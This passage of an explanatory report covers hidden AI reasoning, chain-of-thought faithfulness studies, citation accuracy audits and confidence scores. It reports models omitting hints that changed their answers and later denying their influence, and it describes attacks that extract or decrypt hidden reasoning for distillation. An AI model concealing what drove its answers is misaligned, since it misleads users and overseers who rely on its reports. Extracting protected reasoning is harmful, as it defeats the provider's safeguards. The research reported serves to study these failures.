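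Google Threat Intelligence Group gives more specific evidence in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The report describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping their competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts or logs behind them. They date from 2026, so they can't show why Google and Anthropic switched to summaries in May 2025. But they are good evidence that rivals wanted the reasoning. They also suggest that hiding it protects it only partly, because DeepSeek could still ask for an imitation of it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines whether hiding chains of thought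 prevents this sort of theft, and its title implies that hiding them doesn't.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's API now checks whether a developer has changed the messages, tools or standing instructions that came before a piece of encrypted reasoning. If so, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to discard the reasoning and continue without it.

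The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only those created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. Accounts also can't reuse reasoning produced by an unrelated account on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and some other models.

Many developers routinely edit conversations to shorten a long history, insert a reminder or give an agent a new tool halfway through a task, and they may now have to adapt their software. Discarding the reasoning instead can make the model use many more tokens, and Anthropic recommends doing so only as a stopgap. It has introduced its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, and says that leaving the history unchanged can reduce costs and response times.

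OpenAI has similar rules, which it also describes as safeguards against distillation. It removes earlier reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models or to a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so when someone edits the earlier conversation. Developers have to request summaries, and may need to verify their organisation to use them with the latest models.

Google likewise provides summaries only on request. Anthropic has no display setting that returns the raw chain of thought. For models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, it also omits the summary by default, though developers can turn it on. Several of the newest models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer if a user asks. For agents, Anthropic is testing a display that hides the reasoning but shows short progress notes, which some models write for the person watching.

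### How well do the other reasons hold up?

The details of these rules are evidence of why companies hid the reasoning. Checking who created a piece of reasoning, and whether it is moving to a weaker model, makes sense as a defence against copying. These checks do little to make a product easier to read or to keep harmful text from customers who only receive it encrypted.

The safety reasons are also real, but they justify less secrecy than the companies now practise. When Anthropic displayed Claude's reasoning in 2025, it expected to encrypt harmful passages only rarely, which suggests it could have kept showing the rest. Reasoning can reveal private instructions, which matters when a shop's customers can read its agent's reasoning, but not when the reader is the developer who wrote the instructions. Attackers could study raw reasoning no matter who it was meant for, but Anthropic raised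 this as a possibility and reported no cases. Separately, OpenAI hopes to protect the chain of thought for monitoring, but that argument depends on whether hiding the text reduces the pressure to tidy it up.

Usability is a good reason to give most people a summary. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem, and that most users can't make sense of such text. He offered the cynical explanation that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning so people wouldn't notice how incoherent it was.

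But a company could deal with unreadable text by showing a summary first and letting interested users open the original. Usability doesn't explain why Google removed the raw text from a developer tool when developers wanted it. It is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's current policy of withholding the original regardless of length, since 95% of Claude 4's chains of thought were short enough to show in full when it came out.

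Speed better explains the newest default, which omits the summary. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the thinking text first. The company had already tried to shorten delays in March 2026, when it reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default because waits had become so long that the program could seem frozen. Anthropic says it reversed that change in April after users said they would rather have more intelligence by default. Omitting the summary saves time without making the answer worse. But speed is no reason to withhold the raw text from a developer who is willing to wait for it.

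The shortened summaries in Codex are harder to explain. The user who complained argued that security couldn't be the reason, since the paid API still supplied the detail. OpenAI could still have been worried about copying, because a subscription might be a cheaper way to collect large amounts of text than an API that charges by the token. The headings may also have been a side effect of a change in how OpenAI delivered summaries, which the user traced in Codex's public code.

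A compromise between raw text and a summary may be possible. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting the chain of thought so that it remains informative to people but is less useful for training. The method removes the model's remarks to itself and changes the order of its intermediate conclusions. In the paper's experiments, this consistently disrupted distillation across models of different sizes and types. The rewritten text would probably suit someone who wants to check or learn from a solution. A developer looking for a fault might still want the original, because a passing doubt or the order of two steps could reveal the fault.

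## Does the reasoning that users see reflect how the model reached its answer?

The reasoning shown to customers can differ from the model's computation for two reasons. The model may write a chain of thought that omits or misstates what produced its answer, and the company may then display a summary that omits part of the chain of thought. If a model mentioned a factor that decided its answer in 70% of its chains of thought, and the summaries kept half of those mentions, customers would see that factor in 35% of cases.

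Researchers know much more about the chain of thought than about the summaries, because anyone can download an open model and read everything it writes.

### The hint test

Researchers can't compare the text with the model's computation directly, so they add an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
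2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C. Nothing else has changed, so the hint is the likely cause.
4. Read the second chain of thought and check whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switched answers

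The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answer and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

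On these figures, even a customer who read every word of the raw reasoning that Anthropic then displayed would usually have missed the hint.

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, which is wrong. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning for hard maths and coding problems raised the faithfulness rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

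The models could answer most of these quiz questions without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might be less able to leave out its real reasons when a task is hard enough to need the chain of thought.

### Why the numbers vary so much

Young ran the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 answers and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test.

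Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that R1 may have changed since, and that the grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The grading method alone can change the result a lot. A second grading system, which searched for key phrases and passed uncertain cases to three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two systems gave 53.9% and 97.3%.

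Comparisons within one study are safer. Young's main grader scored the newer DeepSeek model higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) higher than the older QwQ-32B (56.3%), so faithfulness may be improving in some families of models. The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a concern for consumer products, because customers often tell a chatbot what they already think and seldom give it answers obtained without authorisation.

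*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports more than 9,000 trials on 11 models. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so this figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 25%. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that answered correctly without mentioning the hint had no influence to disclose. Such answers made up 36.3% of the main experiment.

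Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission, but the question itself suggested that there was something to notice. The paper also lists 382 answers that followed a hint without mentioning it, and records a denial in the follow-up for 317 of them. These denials are hard to reconcile with the 99.4%, unless the models usually admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

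Models told to look for hints and report them reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. Warning models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

Most customers read only the answer, which omits the hint more often than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, mentions of hints appeared in 93% of chains of thought and in no answers. This might also explain part of Mehta's figure of 2.0% for GPT-5.2, since OpenAI hides that model's chain of thought and a search of the visible response would miss any mentions in the hidden text.

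### Can reasoning matter if it never mentions the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to recall a fact that supports C, and the fact then leads it to choose C. The chain of thought might accurately describe the fact and its role without mentioning the professor.

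To test this, they separated the effect that a hint has through the chain of thought from the effect it has directly. Let x be the question and xₕ the same question with the hint. Let c be the chain of thought that the model writes for x, and cₕ the one it writes for xₕ. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

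indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. If the probability of answer C starts at 10% and rises to 35% after this swap, the reasoning must carry some of the hint's effect. With the professor hint, the probability rose for all three small models on all three question sets in the main experiment, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, more of the effect generally bypassed the reasoning.

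*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into three models' reasoning across 45,000 samples. The hints reliably changed the answers, so the reasoning was more than an explanation written afterwards. However, the models systematically failed to acknowledge the hints' influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that repeated attempts could reveal a hint the model hadn't mentioned at first, though a customer normally sees only one attempt. When one of Google's small Gemma models answered the same question 16 times, the chance that at least one chain of thought would mention the professor was close to 90%. The chance stayed below 50% for the other small models, and repetition did little to make mentions of the metadata hints more likely.

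The objection is a good reply to the view that chains of thought don't affect the answer, but it is less reassuring to someone reading one. In the cancer example, the argument for fish may have helped to produce the answer, but a patient would still want to know that the model began arguing for fish because of a hint. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful. Their AI judge was also poor at detecting mentions, although two of their main checks gave the same findings when they kept only cases without any words from the hint.

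### Which steps affect the answer?

A reader who wants to know why a model gave an answer also has to work out which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model partway through its reasoning and having it finish 50 times. They did so before and after each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

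effect of a step = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, although the two look equally important on the page.

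Steps like that were rare. In one small model's answers to maths problems, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. AI judges that read the text did better than chance at finding these steps, but even the best judge scored far below the highest score the data allowed. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the job did better, though mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In correct solutions, even these models usually couldn't tell which steps had made the difference.

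They also combined this method with a hint test, using 100 stories in which the model judged whether someone had behaved badly. The share of responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, because the model was usually almost certain of its answer before it wrote anything. This result is in tension with the evidence that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning, but it comes from a single small model. A logically necessary step can also score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

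Models can also keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when each had committed to the correct answer, then compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches detected, 58% came after the estimate had settled, while the model was still writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text at these steps barely changed accuracy. The estimate is only a proxy for what happens inside the model, but a panel that seems to show a model weighing its options may be showing text that did not affect the answer.

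### What do the summaries leave out?

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning of commercial models was more detailed than the summaries the companies display.

Summaries are expected to omit detail, but customers need to know whether they omit anything that would change their view of the answer. A company could measure this with a variant of the hint test. It would collect chains of thought that acknowledge a hint, summarise them in the usual way, and count how many summaries still mention the hint. Outsiders could run the same test with an open model and their own summariser, but the result would not show how well the commercial summaries perform.

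### What do people gain from reading the reasoning?

Reasoning could still help people solve problems or notice mistakes, even if it was unfaithful. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this with 559 people. Each participant solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the rest saw a full chain of thought before they could press a button to reveal the answer.

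The AI was right on exactly five of the ten problems, so participants had plenty of errors to catch. Fernandes and colleagues expected that any form of reasoning would improve performance and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of how well they had done. Neither prediction held up:

- **Summary:** people performed about as well as those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI more and found it more enjoyable to use.
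- **Full reasoning:** people performed worse than those who saw only the answer, and overestimated their own performance by the largest margin.

People in all three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done. Their enjoyment of the system helped explain the size of the error, but their trust in it did not.

The result for summaries is more reliable than the one for full reasoning because GPT-5 supplied the answers both with and without summaries. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used the open model gpt-oss-20b for the group shown full reasoning. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the style of the reasoning and the extra button could still have affected the result. The study therefore doesn't establish that showing GPT-5's chain of thought would make people perform worse.

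Reasoning can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could not check the AI's solutions. Both chains of thought and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

People are better at finding mistakes when they can check the steps and know to look for errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. The original solutions all reached the correct answer, but the researchers planted a single error in some of them and asked participants to find it.

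| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
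| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

Plain text was the best format for finding errors and caused the fewest false alarms, but two more people preferred the plan. That difference is so small that it shows little by itself. Preference and performance differed more clearly for the series of smaller problems. More participants chose it than any other format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but it led them to see the most errors that weren't there.

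Lim and colleagues could not plant the same errors in every format. For the factual questions, they altered only the series of smaller problems and the template, so the comparison is less even than it appears in the table. The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps. A raw chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and a planted error might be harder for a reader to find there.

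Readers find long reasoning hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate how easy each kind was to understand. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought performed best, but people rated those texts the least interpretable and scored the mental effort they required at 4.59 out of 5 on average. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design the text for readers separately from the text used in training. This is a reasonable argument for writing a shorter explanation for customers, provided someone checks whether it helps them find mistakes as well as whether they like it.

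### What can a reasoning panel be used for?

A reasoning panel is most useful when the reader can check the work independently. If a travel assistant recommends a train that leaves too late, the panel may show that the assistant misread the meeting time. If the assistant adds up a hotel bill incorrectly, the customer can redo the sum. She will probably catch more errors if she attempts the problem before reading the reasoning, the order Fernandes and colleagues recommend to designers.

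Developers can use the panel, as they use feature attribution, to decide where to look for a fault. They can then check whether they looked in the right place by making a fix and running the task again.

What appears in the panel is also better evidence than what is missing from it. If the reasoning includes the customer's own opinion as a ground for agreeing with her, she has good reason to discount the agreement, and a developer monitoring its own models can act on this evidence too. If her opinion doesn't appear in the panel, it may still have affected the answer. She can find out more by asking the same question in a new conversation without saying what she thinks, then comparing the answers. Repeating this several times helps, because a model's answers can vary even when the question stays the same.

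## Do the citations in AI answers support what they are attached to?

Unlike a reasoning panel, a citation gives readers a document outside the model to compare with the answer, but the two often don't match. In the largest recent test, an AI judge found that about 61% of citations fully supported the sentences they accompanied. For roughly a quarter, the cited page did not contain the claim at all.

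### Three ways to produce a citation

Suppose a customer asks whether her dishwasher's warranty covers rust. The assistant replies that it does, for two years, and cites a page. Assistants commonly produce such citations in one of three ways, and each allows different mistakes.

The simplest way to add citations is to have the model write them along with the answer. A model working from memory may invent a page that never existed. Many systems reduce this risk by searching first and giving the model the pages they find. Software can then reject any link that isn't among them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches using outside sources retrieved them before the model wrote its answer. But the model may still cite the wrong page or add something that the page doesn't contain. Onweller, Lumer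 and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, point out that retrieval alone does not check whether a source is accessible, relevant or consistent with the claim.

A system can also search for pages that match each claim after the model has written the answer, as 18% of the approaches in the review did. This rules out invented pages, because the links come from a search index. But the closest match may be a page that only shares a subject with the claim, such as one on removing rust from dishwashers. Even if the system finds a page that confirms the two years, the model didn't use that page to write the answer.

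Anthropic's Citations feature instead returns a pointer to an exact passage. A developer supplies the documents, and Anthropic's software splits them into sentences before passing them to Claude with the question. Each citation in the answer gives the passage's location, such as a range of characters or a page number, as Spring AI's *Class Citation* describes. The software extracts the quoted text from the document itself, which prevents misquotation, and Anthropic guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents".

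A valid pointer shows only that the passage exists. If the warranty covers rust for two years on models sold since 2024, Claude could point to the right sentence but leave out the sale date condition. The document could also be out of date. The feature also doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation. In an example about extracting fields from a document, Anthropic tells developers to check for missing citations. The method suits a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals or a legal research database. On the open web, a system also has to select which pages are worth including.

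### What CiteTrace measured

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations that AI models give when they search the web. Its dataset, CiteTrace, starts with 11,200 questions that people posted in 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming. In March and April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with search switched on and no instructions about how to cite. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers discarded those with pages they couldn't fetch or sentences they couldn't assess, which left 761,495 to score.

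An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, classified the questions, pages and sentences. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5 based on those labels, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- Alignment is how well the purpose of the page fits the question. A sales page is a poor source for a factual question, for example. Only 5.1% of citations failed.
- Suitability is how well the kind of source fits the subject. On medical topics, official institutions score 5 and personal blogs score 1, but on programming, forums score 5. The researchers set these values in advance and had experts check them. On this measure, 27.1% failed.
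- Fidelity is how well the sentence reflects the page, and 30.6% failed.

In 24.5% of all citations, the claim was missing from the cited page, and in another 6.1% the page contained only loosely related material. Seo and colleagues write that this combined 30.6% "distort their sources", but most of these citations don't change anything the source says. They gave passing scores to overstatements (7.1%) and contradictions (1.1%), reasoning that a reader who opens the page can at least find the claim there in some form. Someone who expects a citation to be right would count those as failures too, which raises the failure rate to 38.8%.

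In other cases the judge may have been too strict. The paper's example of a fabricated claim is GPT-5's statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, which linked to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page. The page doesn't give that percentage, but it estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which works out to 99.4% survival. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of a 200-citation sample, but people following the same rubric might also reject a correct calculation.

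### Good quotations from poor sources

Fidelity failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. The company with the fewest fidelity failures had one of the highest rates of unsuitable sources, while the company with the most fidelity failures had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources.

| Company | Fidelity failures | Unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
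| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media. Claude's models took about 12% from official institutions and about a third from blogs and social media. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, for example, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog, which did contain the claim.

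Blogs may be easier to cite accurately because many bloggers write to answer common questions, so their posts contain sentences a model can repeat as they are. Official pages are more likely to contain statistics or rules that the model has to interpret, as GPT-5 did with the Covid figures.

Seo and colleagues' results don't suggest that a company must choose between fidelity and suitable sources, although the researchers call this pattern a trade-off. Google's models failed on each measure nearly a third of the time. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, and its sources were only slightly less suitable. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures.

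Models from the same company generally had similar results, even when one was much larger. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation between models in suitability and 88% in fidelity. This is probably because a company's models share a search system, which determines the pages they can cite. Fidelity also depends on how the model uses those pages, which would explain why the choice of model within a company mattered more for fidelity than for suitability.

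The 88% and 96% describe differences between the ten models' averages, so they are of little use for judging any single citation. Which model wrote a citation explains only about 9% of the variation in fidelity between citations. The cause is also uncertain, because outsiders can't connect one company's model to another's search system to see what changes.

The way the researchers collected the sentences may explain part of the gap in fidelity. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which could include a claim that the citation was not meant to cover. For Anthropic, they took the "cited_text" field, which according to Spring AI contains text from the source document. In the blood-donation example, the sentence attributed to Claude matches the fitness blog almost word for word, including a bracketed remark about "a recipe for injury".

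If the same thing happened throughout, the judge was often comparing a page with a quotation from that same page, and we can learn little from Anthropic's low failure rate about the sentences Claude wrote. Without Anthropic, failure rates range from 18.0% to 44.9% across models, and the supposed trade-off looks weaker. The quotation problem doesn't affect the suitability scores, because they depend only on the page.

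The researchers also excluded 36.8% of the original citations because their software couldn't retrieve the pages. Forums and social media sites often block automated access, and the software couldn't read PDFs. Seo and colleagues therefore consider their failure rates lower bounds. This is plausible for suitability, since forums and blogs are poor sources on medicine and law, although many of the missing PDFs were research papers or official documents. It is less convincing for fidelity, because a page that blocks software may still support the claim that cites it.

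Readers couldn't check about 15% of the Google models' citations because the pages were entirely unreachable, compared with 2% to 5% for the other models. In one case, GPT-5 cited a US government climate assessment on a website that had closed months earlier.

### How often does an answer contain a bad citation?

Most answers contain several citations, so the chance of meeting at least one bad one is higher than the failure rate for a single citation. If each citation has a 30.6% chance of failing, independently of the others, then for an answer with seven citations

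P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.306)⁷ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%.

In practice, the failures aren't independent. Gemini 3 Flash was close to this example, averaging 7.2 citations per answer with a fidelity failure rate of 30.0%, but only 64.8% of its answers contained a fidelity failure. Bad citations probably cluster in certain answers. Some answers also have only one or two citations, so they are more likely to be free of errors.

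The proportion is higher if failures of alignment and suitability also count, ranging from 71.3% of answers for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The abstract of *Verified Misguidance* gives the maximum as 96% and other parts of the paper give 90%, but the detailed results support 96%. The paper describes both figures as shares of users, which nobody measured. The 96% is the share of one model's answers with at least one failure of any kind, so an answer would be included even if it cited a single unsuitable blog among a dozen good sources.

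### Has citation fidelity improved?

The problem has existed since the products launched. According to Seo and colleagues, a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify the news articles that excerpts came from. A tool could do well at that and still attach the wrong page to a sentence in its own answer, so the test can't show whether citations have supported their statements more or less often since 2023.

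The best evidence of change comes from two tests of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above ordinary search results. The AI company Oumi ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025 and February 2026 for the New York Times, whose article the Miami Herald published as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Between the tests, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of searches that produced a correct and fully supported answer therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

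One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer's three links led to a Facebook page that didn't give an opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that the questions came from a benchmark that contains errors and don't reflect what people search for. These are reasonable objections to the accuracy figures, but any errors in the benchmark would have been in both tests, so they can't easily explain why the links became less useful. The article acknowledges that Oumi's checking software could also have made mistakes.

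Another audit of the same product gives a much better result. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims, and found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The rate could be as low as 5.3%, because the researchers didn't collect social media pages that might have supported some of these claims.

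However, Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Overviews cited a median of eight sources, so a reader might have to open several to find the one that supports a given claim. Many of the searches were also about simple matters, and about half concerned sport.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions and found worse results. It put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the statements in the AI overviews with the pages cited for them. The pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, for instance, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages recommended this. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation.

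The questions came from a benchmark for medical chatbots and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims about health, but they checked only 74 overviews and used their more lenient rule.

| Test | Date | What the checker compared | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | 2023 | Statements with their citations | 51.5% |
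| Oumi | October 2025 | Correct Google answers with their links | 63% |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Correct Google answers with their links | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Claims with every page cited in the overview | 89.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Sentences from ten models with one cited page | 61.2% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Health statements with the pages cited for them | 56.7% |

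There is no good evidence that citation fidelity has improved since 2023. The tests differ too much to show a trend, and the only two that used the same questions show a decline for one product over four months. Seo and colleagues suggest repeating their 11,200 questions every quarter, which would provide comparable results over time.

It is also unclear whether AI answers rely on worse sources than ordinary search. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. Xu and colleagues found the cited sites more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less so than the top three. The comparison with the top results is more useful, because people seldom read far down the page. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites an audit of chat assistants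 in which 71.4% to 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

### When a correct citation isn't faithful

These tests measure whether a citation is correct, meaning that the source supports the claim. A citation is faithful only if the model also took the claim from that source. Wallat and colleagues made this distinction in a 2025 paper on AI systems that retrieve documents. If a model uses what it learned in training to answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the system later finds and cites an encyclopaedia page that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

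A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check a fact, provided she opens it. Faithfulness, meaning that the system actually based its answer on the cited source, matters more when the evidence is mixed. A system that writes an answer first and then searches for support will tend to find pages that agree with it, so a reader may see five supporting links without learning that five other pages disagree.

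Whether the model actually drew its answer from the cited source also matters to a developer who has to correct a mistake. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers that they have 60 days to return a product and cites an old policy. The developer deletes the policy, but the assistant keeps giving the same answer because the model learned the old rule in training. The old policy did say 60 days, so the citation supported the answer, but it misled the developer about where the answer came from.

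Agnoli and colleagues had an AI model grade Google's health answers against criteria written by doctors. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well the cited pages supported an answer and how accurate and complete the answer was. Answers without citations scored about the same (40.4% of the available points) as those with them (39.2%). Gemini may have relied mostly on what it had learned in training, with the system finding matching links afterwards. Another possibility is that the pages were out of date or conflicted with medical consensus, so following them closely didn't help. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without search.

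An example from CiteTrace also suggests that a model answered from memory. When asked to compare two systems that detect objects in images, a Grok model correctly described one as having 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. These details come from the original research paper, but the model cited a tutorial that doesn't mention them. The citation was therefore incorrect, and probably unfaithful as well.

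A more direct test would be to change the source. A developer could edit the return policy to allow 45 days, ask again and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model is using the document; otherwise, it may be relying on memory, or it may be reasonably rejecting an edit that contradicts a well-known fact. Using an invented detail about a fictional product would avoid that conflict. Developers can run this test on documents they supply, but it is much harder with web search, where outsiders control neither the pages nor the index.

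## What happened to confidence scores and other signs of uncertainty?

Citations let a reader check claims, but an answer may contain a dozen claims and she may have time to check only two. Confidence scores could help her choose which ones. Researchers have several ways to get rough confidence scores from a language model, but little of this reaches people who use chat assistants. OpenAI gives developers GPT-5.2's token probabilities only if they switch off the model's reasoning. Google had a button that coloured doubtful statements in Gemini's answers, but by October 2026 Google's help page no longer described the button. Neither company's documentation gives a reason.

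### Where the scores come from

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. If it gives "1986" a probability of 0.9, a developer can treat that as a sign of how sure the model is. Companies supply these figures as logarithms, called logprobs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logprobs simply add up:

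log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

A confidence score based on word probabilities measures how likely the model was to write those words, which isn't the same as how likely they are to be true. A model may divide its probability between "1986" and "in 1986", so that each gets a low score even though they give the same answer. It may also be almost certain to repeat a popular myth.

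Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and this disagreement is a clear warning. The real date is in autumn. With longer answers, software has to work out which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how widely answers vary in meaning, whatever their wording.

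Asking a model the same question repeatedly takes more computation, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered two or three in all ten attempts, although there is only one.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as a percentage or with a phrase such as "I think". This works even when a company hides the token probabilities. But the model produces "80% sure" the way it produces any other text, so the number still needs checking against results.

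Finally, a model can decline to answer, which in effect shows that its confidence is below some threshold. It can also give a less precise answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of guessing "September 30".

### Measuring calibration

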